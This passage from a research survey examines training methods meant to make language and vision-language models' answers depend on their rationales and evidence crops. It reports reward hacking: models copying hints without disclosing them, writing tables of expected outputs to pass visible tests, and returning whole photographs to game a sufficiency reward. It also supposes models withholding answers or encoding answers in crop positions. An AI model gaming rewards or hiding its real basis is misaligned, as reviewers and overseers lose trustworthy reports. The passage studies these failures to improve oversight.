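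- The last method, called FACT, disturbs the internal representation of the prompt during the update, so that the model can't rely on it as much.

When the trained model answers new questions, it can read the prompt as usual. The methods therefore discourage the shortcut without making it impossible.

Jia and colleagues first tried these methods on arithmetic with Gemma3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. Each problem came with a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and the model earned a reward for the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to copy the guess. It followed wrong guesses increasingly often during training but seldom mentioned them in its rationale. With each of the four changes, the guessed number appeared in the rationale much more often. Most versions still levelled off at about 75% accuracy, which a model can reach by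 always copying. The rationale-only gradient did best on problems with wrong guesses, so it seems to have reduced copying as well as making it more visible.

Counting mentions of the guess is an imperfect test because most guesses were right, so a model that worked out the answer without using the guess would often write the same number. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the guess in either the prompt or the rationale, and measured how much each change shifted the answer's probabilities. With ordinary training, the answers became more sensitive to the prompt. With the two masks or the rationale-only gradient, they were at least about as sensitive to the rationale as to the prompt. This is good evidence that these methods made the answers depend more on the rationale, though only for a very small model and one kind of shortcut.

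In the other experiments, the training changes mainly affected what the models disclosed in their rationales. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. They learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. The smaller model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned this trick in their rationales. They mentioned it much more often with every training change except the gradient mask, but none of the changes stopped them from using it.

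In the last experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints. When they then added wrong hints, the model trained with the rationale-only gradient followed them about as often as the model trained the ordinary way. But its rationale reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases, while this became less common during ordinary training. Using the rationale-only gradient didn't reduce accuracy on problems without hints. Jia and colleagues couldn't apply the two masks to this model because the resources the masks require grow with the square of the text's length.

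### Training on altered rationales

Other methods start by changing a rationale and then train the model on the results. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step with an irrelevant fact and let the model continue. Each altered rationale gets the score

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

where *q* is the question, *a* the original answer, *r* the original rationale and *r*⁽ⁱ⁾ the version with step *i* replaced and a new continuation. A high score means that the replacement made the original answer much less probable. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tune the model on the new continuations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and also train it to give the right answer. This is supervised training, so there is no reward.

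In tests on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method increased dependence on every benchmark. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the average score rose from 0.58 to 1.33, which means that replacing a step typically made the original answer 1.8 times less probable before training and 3.8 times less probable afterwards. Part of the increase might come from the model learning to be misled by irrelevant facts, since it trains on continuations distorted by them. That can't be the whole explanation, because dependence also rose when Swaroop and colleagues removed the later part of a rationale without inserting anything.

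The extra dependence sometimes came with lower accuracy. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Swaroop and colleagues' Mistral model fell from 50% to 41%. They report no significant change in accuracy, but the stated error ranges don't overlap. When they left out the training on right answers, Qwen3-8B's dependence score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but its accuracy was 39%, compared with 87% for the normal version of the method.

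Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, go further and block the direct route from question to answer when the model is in use. They first fine-tune the model on three kinds of altered example. In the first, a different rationale leads to a different answer to the same question. In the second, the question contains a misleading cue, but the rationale and answer stay the same. In the third, the question is missing. Then, when the model writes its answer, a mask prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question. They can still attend to the rationale and, in multiple-choice tests, the answer options.

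On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the method's combined score from four tests of faithfulness was on average 37% higher than the best competing method's, with about the same accuracy. When the mask and the fine-tuning were tested separately, the mask produced most of the gain. For Llama-3.1-8B on an easy science test, the combined score was 0.165 with neither, 0.217 with only the fine-tuning, 0.627 with only the mask and 0.646 with both. Part of the mask's gain is expected from its design, because one of the tests replaces the rationale with dots, and a model that also can't read the question has little information to base an answer on.

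Even with the mask, the answer may not depend on the words of the rationale. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still read the question while it forms its internal representation of each word, so information from the question can reach the answer through those representations. Accuracy was lower when they instead deleted the question and had the model answer from the rationale alone.

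Basu and Chakraborty propose a more direct reward. During training, they randomly remove a step and reward the model if its answer changes. They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 problems, in one pass through the data. They report an average training reward of −0.14, or −0.13 with an added safeguard, compared with −0.34 for ordinary GRPO. But these methods optimise different things, and the comparison doesn't show whether training made answers depend more on the steps.

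Another figure from the experiment suggests that the answers hardly depended on the reasoning steps. The safeguard measures how much the answer probabilities change when one step is removed, with zero meaning no change. Its value was 0.0000035. The safeguard was supposed to keep this value above −0.05, but the measure can never be negative, so this condition was always met. A model could also exploit a reward of this kind by answering erratically whenever any sentence is missing.

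### When the photograph stays in view

In a vision-language model, the photograph is part of the prompt, so the direct route from *P* to *A* includes looking at the picture again, and this is often the best route available. A calculation step is also more useful to the model than a box. Once a model has written "36", it can subtract five without multiplying again, but a box around the bucket doesn't contain its colour. A sentence such as "The bucket is red" is a closer equivalent, because the model can read the answer from it. This fits the results for the dementia model that Le-Duc and colleagues studied, in which correct descriptions improved diagnoses far more than correct boxes written as text. We should therefore be cautious about applying results on written reasoning to written boxes.

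The effect of difficulty seems more likely to carry over, since Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on its crops much more for VisualNeedle than for V* Bench. But DeepEyes hardly used its crops even on questions it often got wrong, so harder questions alone may not make a model rely on its crops.

Blocking the direct route from input to answer would also affect models that use images differently. A complete rationale is a reasonable goal for a word problem, because a sentence or two can restate everything that matters, but no rationale of ordinary length can restate a photograph. As with driving plans, exact positions would be lost if the answer could draw only on the written reasoning. For a model that zooms, a developer could block the full photograph and leave the crop available. This would make sense for a question about the colour of one bucket, but it would hurt accuracy on questions about two distant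 objects if the crop showed only one of them.

Even then, the model would write its box and notes while seeing the whole picture, so the internal representations of those words might contain the bucket's colour even if the words didn't mention it. A stricter check would be Liu and colleagues' sufficiency test, with the written notes added to the crop and a fresh copy of the model as the judge.

The measures would need adjusting too. *D* and *N* add up the responses of all the tokens in the prompt and the rationale. The harbour photograph contains about 18,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, while a rationale may have only a hundred words. Many models shrink the photograph or merge patches, but the image can still contribute far more tokens than the rationale. *D* could then be high even if each patch had little effect. Comparing two models on the same photographs, with rationales of similar length,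 would be safer than drawing strong conclusions from either number alone.

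## Rewards designed to make the answer depend on the step

Model Q, the imaginary model that boxes the right object but answers from the full photograph, can earn most of the rewards described so far because they score the box and the answer separately. Several newer training methods aim to tie the answer more closely to the evidence. One test of such a method is whether Q could earn its reward too. Another is to change the evidence and see whether the trained model's answer changes. This second test is useful because a model will usually do well on the measure that its own reward used.

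### Evidence that suffices on its own

Liu and colleagues responded to the arbitrary crops they had found with a method called sufficient-component cause learning. After each rollout, a judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives only the crops and their coordinates and tries to answer the question. The reward is

$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\, s \cdot \min\left(\frac{\bar v}{v},\, 2\right)$$

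where *s* is 1 if the judge answers correctly and 0 otherwise, *v* is the number of image tokens in the rollout's crops, and *v̄* is the average of *v* over the group. Smaller crops contain fewer tokens. If the average is 400, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens adds 1 to the reward, one of 400 adds 0.5, and one of 1,600 adds 0.125. An insufficient crop adds nothing, however small it is. The method needs no reference boxes.

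Liu and colleagues used 2,700 worked examples to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom, then ran 80 rounds of GRPO on the training questions from DeepEyes. They trained other copies of the model with different rewards and had GPT-4o judge the crops. The table gives the combined area of each rollout's crops as a share of the photograph, the number of zooms on V* Bench, and the share of questions for which the crops were sufficient.

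| Reward | Crop area, V* | Zooms, V* | Sufficient, V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 14.9% | 1.4 | 28.8% | 35.2% | 26.9% |
| Also sufficiency, no size term | 199.2% | 2.0 | 58.1% | 58.6% | 53.6% |
| Also sufficiency and size | 4.3% | 1.0 | 75.9% | 51.4% | 44.7% |

The model trained with the full reward also did much better on V* Bench than the released Pixel Reasoner model, whose crops were sufficient for 41.0% of the questions.

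The second row shows the model that exploited the sufficiency reward by returning the whole photograph. GPT-4o could answer only 58.1% of the V* questions from that model's crops, presumably because the objects were still too small to make out. A model trained this way might even depend entirely on its crop, reading the bucket's colour from the second copy of the photograph. Dependence alone doesn't make a step useful, because a reviewer would still not learn where the bucket was.

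The size term counts the tokens of all the crops together, so a second crop lowers the bonus, and the model came to zoom only once per question. For HR-Bench questions that involve several objects, the full reward barely improved the crops. They were sufficient for 32.3% of these questions on the 4K version and 24.2% on the 8K version, compared with 30.7% and 23.4% when the reward covered only the answer and the format.

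### Why better evidence may go unused

Only the judge has to answer from the crops. Q can read the colour from the full photograph and still earn the full reward, as long as the judge can read it from Q's crop. The formula also gives credit for a good crop when the model's own answer is wrong. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer with a tight, sufficient crop can earn as much as a right answer with a useless crop.

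Liu and colleagues tested the trained model with the same interventions they had used on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. Replacing its crops with noise lowered accuracy on V* Bench by 3.1 points, from 91.1% to 88.0% (p = 0.07). The significance test implies that seven answers changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. On HR-Bench, accuracy rose by 1.0 point on the 4K version and fell by 1.4 on the 8K version, and neither change was significant. Planting a mistake in the text lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on V* Bench and by about as much on both versions of HR-Bench.

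The crops had therefore improved greatly, but the answers still drew on them directly in only a few cases. The loss of six questions is larger than the change of one question in DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, so the training may have helped a little. Liu and colleagues take the lower p-value as a sign of greater visual influence, but they don't test whether the models differ from each other.

Like the tests on the other two models, this experiment kept the text the model had written after the real crops, so it could have missed any influence the crops had on the answer through that text. A better test would let the model continue freely and would include the matched model trained without the sufficiency reward.

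Better crops can encourage a model to use them, but only indirectly. Model P is assumed to answer with 95% accuracy from a right crop and 25% from a wrong one. If the full photograph gives 70% accuracy, relying on crops improves accuracy once more than about 64% of them are right. A sufficiency reward can raise the share of right crops above that level, after which the ordinary answer reward encourages the model to use them. If the photograph already gives 93% accuracy, about 97% of the crops would have to be right. On questions this easy, improving the crops gives the model almost no incentive to use them.

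### Rewarding crops for showing the right thing

Hou and colleagues trained CodeV with a less demanding test, in a method they call tool-aware policy optimization. A judge looks at the question and at each result the model's code returns, and scores whether the result contains any useful evidence. With *n* tool calls, the reward is

$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t$$

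where *r*ₜ is the score for call *t* and the answer carries more weight than the tools. Invalid coordinates and repeated, pointless crops lower the score. The judge doesn't see the model's code or reasoning, because early attempts to grade those were unreliable and expensive.

A crop earns the reward if it contains one relevant object. If the question is whether the bucket is to the left of the stall, a crop of the bucket earns the reward even though nobody could answer the question from it. This makes sense for a model that inspects one object at a time, and it avoids the pressure toward a single crop that Liu and colleagues' size term creates. But Q could also earn this reward, because the judge never checks what the answer was based on.

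Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 333,000 worked examples, then ran 200 updates of reinforcement learning. With an answer reward alone, the model increasingly reasoned only in text and averaged 67.5% on perception tests. With the tool reward, it averaged 69.7%.

Hou and colleagues ran four tests, in which they replaced the returned images with random crops or noise, masked them, or removed them. Across these tests, 8.0% to 9.6% of CodeV's answers on V* Bench changed, compared with 1.0% to 5.8% for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. CodeV's answers therefore depend somewhat more on its crops, though the difference is about a dozen questions. Hou and colleagues credit the tool reward, but CodeV also learned from different worked examples, and the comparison doesn't include the version of CodeV trained on the answer reward alone.

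Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, use reference boxes instead of a judge. In their method, visual rationale learning, each crop *k* with an IoU of *u*ₖ earns

$$r_k = \begin{cases} R_0 + \eta\, n_k & \text{if } u_k > h_0 \\ -R_0 & \text{if } u_k < h_0 \end{cases}$$

A crop whose IoU is below the threshold *h*₀ gets a penalty of *R*₀. One above it gets a bonus of *R*₀, plus *η* for each of the *n*ₖ full steps of a fixed size above the threshold. The program averages these scores over the crops, subtracts a penalty for redundant zooms, and adds the result to the rewards for answer and format. It also gives good crops extra credit and bad ones less if the rollout did well, and penalizes bad crops further if it did poorly.

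When the threshold was 0.5 from the start, the model received so many penalties that it stopped zooming. At 0.2, it got rewards for sloppy crops. The final version started with a lenient threshold and made it stricter as the model improved.

After 80 rounds of training on 8,000 questions, the model answered 90.4% of the V* questions correctly, and 87.3% of its zooms hit the evidence. A version trained without the reward for crops stopped zooming but still answered 87.6% correctly, about five questions fewer. The photograph alone was evidently enough for most of this test, so an accurate crop doesn't show whether the answer came from the crop or the full photograph. The accuracy figures can't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that the method makes each visual action contribute meaningfully to the reasoning, because Q would get the same reward for equally accurate crops and answers.

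### Saying "unknown" when the evidence is gone

A model that answers "red" because most buckets are red should give the same answer when someone paints over the bucket. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, build a penalty for this into training. They use three versions of each photograph: the original, one with the evidence masked, and one with irrelevant regions masked. The last version keeps the model from learning to say "unknown" whenever it sees a mask. The reward for the answer is

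$$R_{\text{ans}} = \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[\text{right}] - \gamma_u\,\mathbb{1}[\text{unknown}] & \text{if the evidence is visible} \\ \rho\,\mathbb{1}[\text{unknown}] - \gamma_g\,\mathbb{1}[\text{not unknown}] - \gamma_c\,\mathbb{1}[\text{right}] & \text{if it is masked} \end{cases}$$

where *ρ* and the three *γ*s are positive. When the bucket is masked, "unknown" earns *ρ*, "green" costs *γ*_g and "red" costs *γ*_g + *γ*_c. The correct answer is therefore the most expensive one, because the model had no proper basis for it. Further terms reward the right format and boxes that overlap with the evidence and not with irrelevant regions. The term for boxes doesn't apply when the evidence is masked.

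Software located the evidence for about 100,000 training images. One model extracted key phrases from each question, and a detector and a text-recognition program found the matching regions. These programs can miss evidence. For example, if the bucket's reflection is still visible in the water, a model that reads the colour from it gets the heaviest penalty even though its answer is sensible.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way and tested the resulting model, DeFacto, on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. When they masked that evidence, DeFacto answered "unknown" 64.1% of the time, compared with 33.1% for DeepEyes and 46.1% for GRIT, another model that writes boxes. When they replaced the whole image, the rates were 61.4%, 40.3% and 46.3%. DeFacto still gave an answer in over a third of cases where it should have had no evidence to use. DeepEyes and GRIT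 hadn't been trained to say "unknown" as DeFacto had, so the comparison also reflects that training.

Accuracy on unmasked images was 60.8% with the full reward and 56.8% for a version trained with GRPO but without the penalties for unsupported answers or the reward for boxes. Either the penalties or the box reward could explain the gain.

DeFacto rewards a model for depending on part of the photograph, which Q already does. Q reads the bucket's colour from the full picture, so it can answer "unknown" when the bucket disappears and earn the whole reward without using its own box. The method can discourage guessing from habit, which is valuable, but it still lets the model get its answer from the photograph without using the box.

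### Attention at the words that need the image

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) applies a similar intervention to single words in the rationale. The method begins with supervised training, in which the model writes a special token before it reasons and learns to direct about 80% of that token's attention to the image patches inside boxes around the evidence. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one.

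In the reinforcement learning stage, the program computes the model's predictions for each token of a response twice, first with the original image and then with the evidence masked:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, \tilde p_t)$$

Here *p*ₜ and *p̃*ₜ are the probabilities of possible next tokens in the two cases, and *D*ₜ measures how far apart they are. In "The bucket beside the stall is red", masking the bucket should affect "red" a lot and "the" almost not at all. The program divides the average attention that image-dependent tokens give to the image by the average for all other tokens. The rollout earns a bonus if the answer is right and this ratio exceeds 2.

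The bonus improved accuracy. On seven benchmarks of mathematics and general image questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 47.9% after ordinary GRPO, 49.2% when attention training came first, and 51.3% when the bonus was added to that training. In a smaller model, giving the bonus too much weight made answers less consistent across versions of the same problem than using no bonus.

The intervention identifies words that depend on the image, but the bonus rewards how much attention those words give to the image relative to other words. Suppose image-dependent words give 30% of their attention to the image and other words give 20%. The ratio is 1.5, so there is no bonus. If the other words drop to 14%, the ratio rises to 2.1 and the model earns the bonus, even though the image-dependent words still give the image only 30%. The attention can also go to any part of the image, including the seagull.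 Even if "red" in the rationale depends on the bucket, the final answer may not depend on the sentence containing it.

To measure the use of visual evidence, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash read responses to 788 geometry and other mathematics problems and judge what share of the correctly stated visual facts served as premises later in the reasoning. The share was 66.7% for *Faithful-MR1* and 63.3% for the starting model. The researchers report that this share tracks accuracy better than the number of facts stated. But the starting model had the second-highest share of the five models and by far the lowest accuracy, at 26.5%, while the model with the lowest share got 41.8% right. A judge can also only check whether a fact reappears in the written argument. Changing the fact and letting the model continue would show whether the answer depends on it.

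### Comparing the real crop with another one

MedPACT, a method for medical images, makes a crop swap part of the reward. Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment*, score each zoom call by its effect on *U*, the probability the model gives to the right answer among the available options. The immediate credit is

$$C_{\text{imm}} = \min(U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{before}},\; U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{control}})$$

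*U*_before is the value just before the call, *U*_real the value after the requested crop, and *U*_control the average value after three crops of the same size from elsewhere in the image. In the harbour example, suppose these values are 0.55, 0.90 and 0.60. The call gets a credit of 0.30, rather than the full increase of 0.35, because the irrelevant crops alone raise the probability by 0.05 on average. For Q, the real crop and the irrelevant ones have the same effect, so the credit can't be positive. CounterCredit, the method that rewards only zooms that were needed and used, makes a similar comparison.

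The second kind of credit covers crops that don't contain the answer but show where to look next. Suppose the first crop shows only the sign of the ice-cream stall, and the model then zooms in just beside it and finds the bucket. Visual Evidence Gain would give the first crop no credit for this. MedPACT has the model propose its next action after the real crop and after irrelevant ones, then carries out both sets of proposals with the real crop in place:

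$$G = E_{b \sim \text{real}}\,[Q(h, b)] - E_{b \sim \text{control}}\,[Q(h, b)]$$

Here *h* is the history with the real crop, *b* is an action (another zoom or stopping), and *Q*(*h*, *b*) is the probability of the right answer after that action. Since *h* is the same in both terms, the difference comes only from the choice of action. If zooms proposed after seeing the sign lead to the right answer with an average probability of 0.80, and those proposed without seeing it with 0.50, *G* is 0.30. The model gets this credit only to the extent that looking at the sign and then acting also beats answering at once or acting without the sign. This condition should discourage unnecessary steps.

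The program takes the larger of the two credits, reduces its size by 0.05, multiplies it by 0.2 and adds the result to the advantage of the zoom call's tokens. A credit of 0.30 becomes 0.05, which is small compared with outcome advantages that are often around 1. GRPO doesn't divide this result by the group's standard deviation, so it stays at 0.05 even when all the answers in a group are right, whereas a bonus for boxes can become an advantage of 1 or more.

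Cheng and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on 10,171 medical questions. They kept only questions that the larger model, before this training, got right in one to six of eight attempts, which removed many that it could already answer reliably. They required half of the rollouts to begin with a zoom so that the model couldn't abandon the tool before learning when it was useful. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

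| Credit for zooms | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, answer reward only | 56.7% |
| Immediate | 59.5% |
| For guiding the next action | 60.6% |
| Both | 62.5% |

The model zoomed about once for every two questions. When the researchers spread the same credit over all the tokens in a rollout, the model made a third more zoom calls and was slightly less accurate. Estimating the credit takes a lot of computation, since a single zoom can require 24 sampled actions and 29 readings of the answer probabilities.

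MedPACT rewards useful zooms but doesn't directly train the answer to follow the crop. Q could stop zooming when a zoom earns no credit, which would remove decorative steps without making any answer depend on a crop. That would still be an improvement for a reviewer. Measuring how much the remaining answers depend on the crops would require swapping crops in both the finished model and the version trained on the answer alone, because the accuracy figures don't measure this dependence.

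### A bonus for dependence itself

The most direct approach is to change the step and reward the model if its answer changes. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with text. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at given moments whether to speak up or stay silent. The reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

where *d* is 1 if the model decides differently after its complete reasoning than after a truncated version of it. A right decision earns 1 if the rest of the reasoning made no difference and 1.3 if it did. Merely displaying a rationale is no longer enough to earn the bonus.

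Training with this reward made little difference to the quality of the decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the model scored 0.536 before reinforcement learning, 0.520 after training on accuracy alone and 0.549 with the bonus. Mendi and Bent found that these differences were within the variation between training runs. GRPO couldn't correct the model's confident mistakes, because all the rollouts for such a question ended in the same wrong decision and received no reward.

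Cutting the reasoning short is an imperfect way to measure whether the decisions came to depend more on it. With reasoning switched off, the starting model spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned. Truncation might therefore push the model partway back toward speaking, whatever the missing sentences contained. A decision to stay silent would then earn the bonus because the reasoning was long enough, even if its content didn't matter. Mendi and Bent warn about this confusion and use neutral filler text as a control in their audits.

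A model could also earn such a bonus by withholding an answer it already has. Suppose a developer rewards the increase in the probability of "red" from before the zoom to after it. A model that can read the colour from the full photograph might go from 0.95 to 0.97 and earn 0.02. If it first wrote "The colour is hard to make out from here" and gave "red" a probability of only 0.50, it would earn 0.47 for the same final answer. GRPO would reinforce the evasive sentence because rollouts that contain it earn more. Feng and colleagues saw the opposite problem when they rewarded the sum of the scores before and after a tool call. Their model learned to commit to an answer early.

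Withholding would be hard to detect with the usual tests, because the model wouldn't appear saturated before its zoom and the answer would seem to depend on the crop.

MedPACT compares the real crop with an irrelevant one, which offers some protection. A model that becomes confident again after any crop gains nothing, because the irrelevant crop has the same effect. To earn the credit, it would have to stay undecided after a crop of the seagull and commit to an answer only after a crop of the bucket. Its answer would then really depend on the crop, even though it could have answered without it. MedPACT also credits only the tokens of the zoom call, so it doesn't directly reinforce evasive sentences before the call. This protection is incomplete, because the same weights produce the sentences and the call, and zooming from an undecided state still earns more.

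A simple check would be to ask the trained model the same question in a new conversation, without a zoom tool, and require an immediate answer. If "red" has a probability of 0.95 there but 0.50 just before a zoom, either the model is withholding the answer or its reasoning has made it less certain. Running the check on matched models trained with and without the bonus would show whether the bonus is responsible.

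Of the studies discussed here, Mendi and Bent's comes closest to such a check. They trained probes to read the decision from the model's activations. In a model trained to decide without reasoning, the decision was already readable at the end of the prompt, while in the reasoning model it became readable only during the reasoning. Researchers could use the same kind of probe to look for withholding at the point where they cut the reasoning short. If the probe reads "stay silent" there but the model outputs "speak" when forced to decide, its answer may not reflect all the information it has. This wouldn't prove withholding, however, because the model may not be using the information the probe finds.

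### Letting the answer draw only on the selected evidence

Instead of rewarding dependence, a developer can remove the alternative. One stage sees the full photograph and selects a crop *c*. A second stage, a fresh copy of the model or a different one, receives only the crop and the question *q*, so the probability of an answer *a* becomes

$$P(a \mid q, c) \quad \text{instead of} \quad P(a \mid I, q, c)$$

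The image *I* can then affect the answer only through the crop, so Q can't exist in this design, whatever reward the developer uses. Methods that hide the question from a text model while it writes its answer use the same idea, but the question can still leak through the internal representations of the rationale. A fresh second stage avoids that leak because it receives pixels and words, not the first stage's activations.

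The guarantee is limited because the second stage can still ignore the crop and answer "red" on the basis that buckets are usually red. The choice of crop can also signal the answer. If a developer trains both stages together, the first might read the colour from the photograph and then crop any red object, or use the crop's position as a code for the colour. Keeping the second stage fixed or withholding the crop's coordinates makes such a code harder to develop, but questions about relative position may need them.

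Liu and colleagues' sufficiency test gives a rough idea of how much this design would reduce accuracy, because GPT-4o had to answer from the crops and their coordinates alone. The table compares its accuracy with that of the model that made the crops, which also had the photograph as input.

| Questions | Model with photograph and crops | GPT-4o with crops only |
|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, colour or material | 93.9% | 89.6% |
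| V* Bench, relative position | 86.8% | 55.3% |
| HR-Bench 8K, one object | 86.5% | 65.0% |
| HR-Bench 8K, several objects | 56.0% | 24.2% |

The two models differ in ability, and GPT-4o could reply "I don't know", so the gap doesn't measure missing evidence alone. Still, as one would expect, answering from the crop alone lowers scores more on both benchmarks when the question concerns several objects than when it concerns one, although scores on one-object questions still fall by 21.5 points on HR-Bench 8K. A model trained to select evidence for a second stage might learn to include more context. Without a limit on crop size, it could also learn to pass on the whole photograph, as Liu and colleagues' model did.

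The other drawback is that a bad selection usually leads to a wrong answer. Suppose 87% of the crops show the right object, about the rate that visual rationale learning achieved on V* Bench. If the second stage answers correctly for 95% of the right crops and 25% of the wrong ones, it will be about 86% accurate overall. The model from that study scored 90.4% with the photograph still in view. When iVGR boxed only some of the computers on a table and then undercounted them, the others were still visible in the full picture. A second stage given only the boxed computers would have no way to count the rest.

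However, these errors are easier to catch. If the second stage receives a crop of the seagull, a reviewer can see that the answer has no basis, and the model can flag the problem too. This may justify losing a few points of accuracy, but only if someone will check the evidence.

A developer could also keep both routes, taking the final answer from the model that sees everything and checking it against the crop-only answer. If both answers are "red", the crop probably contains enough evidence for that answer, even if the first model didn't use it. If they differ, someone should look at the photograph.
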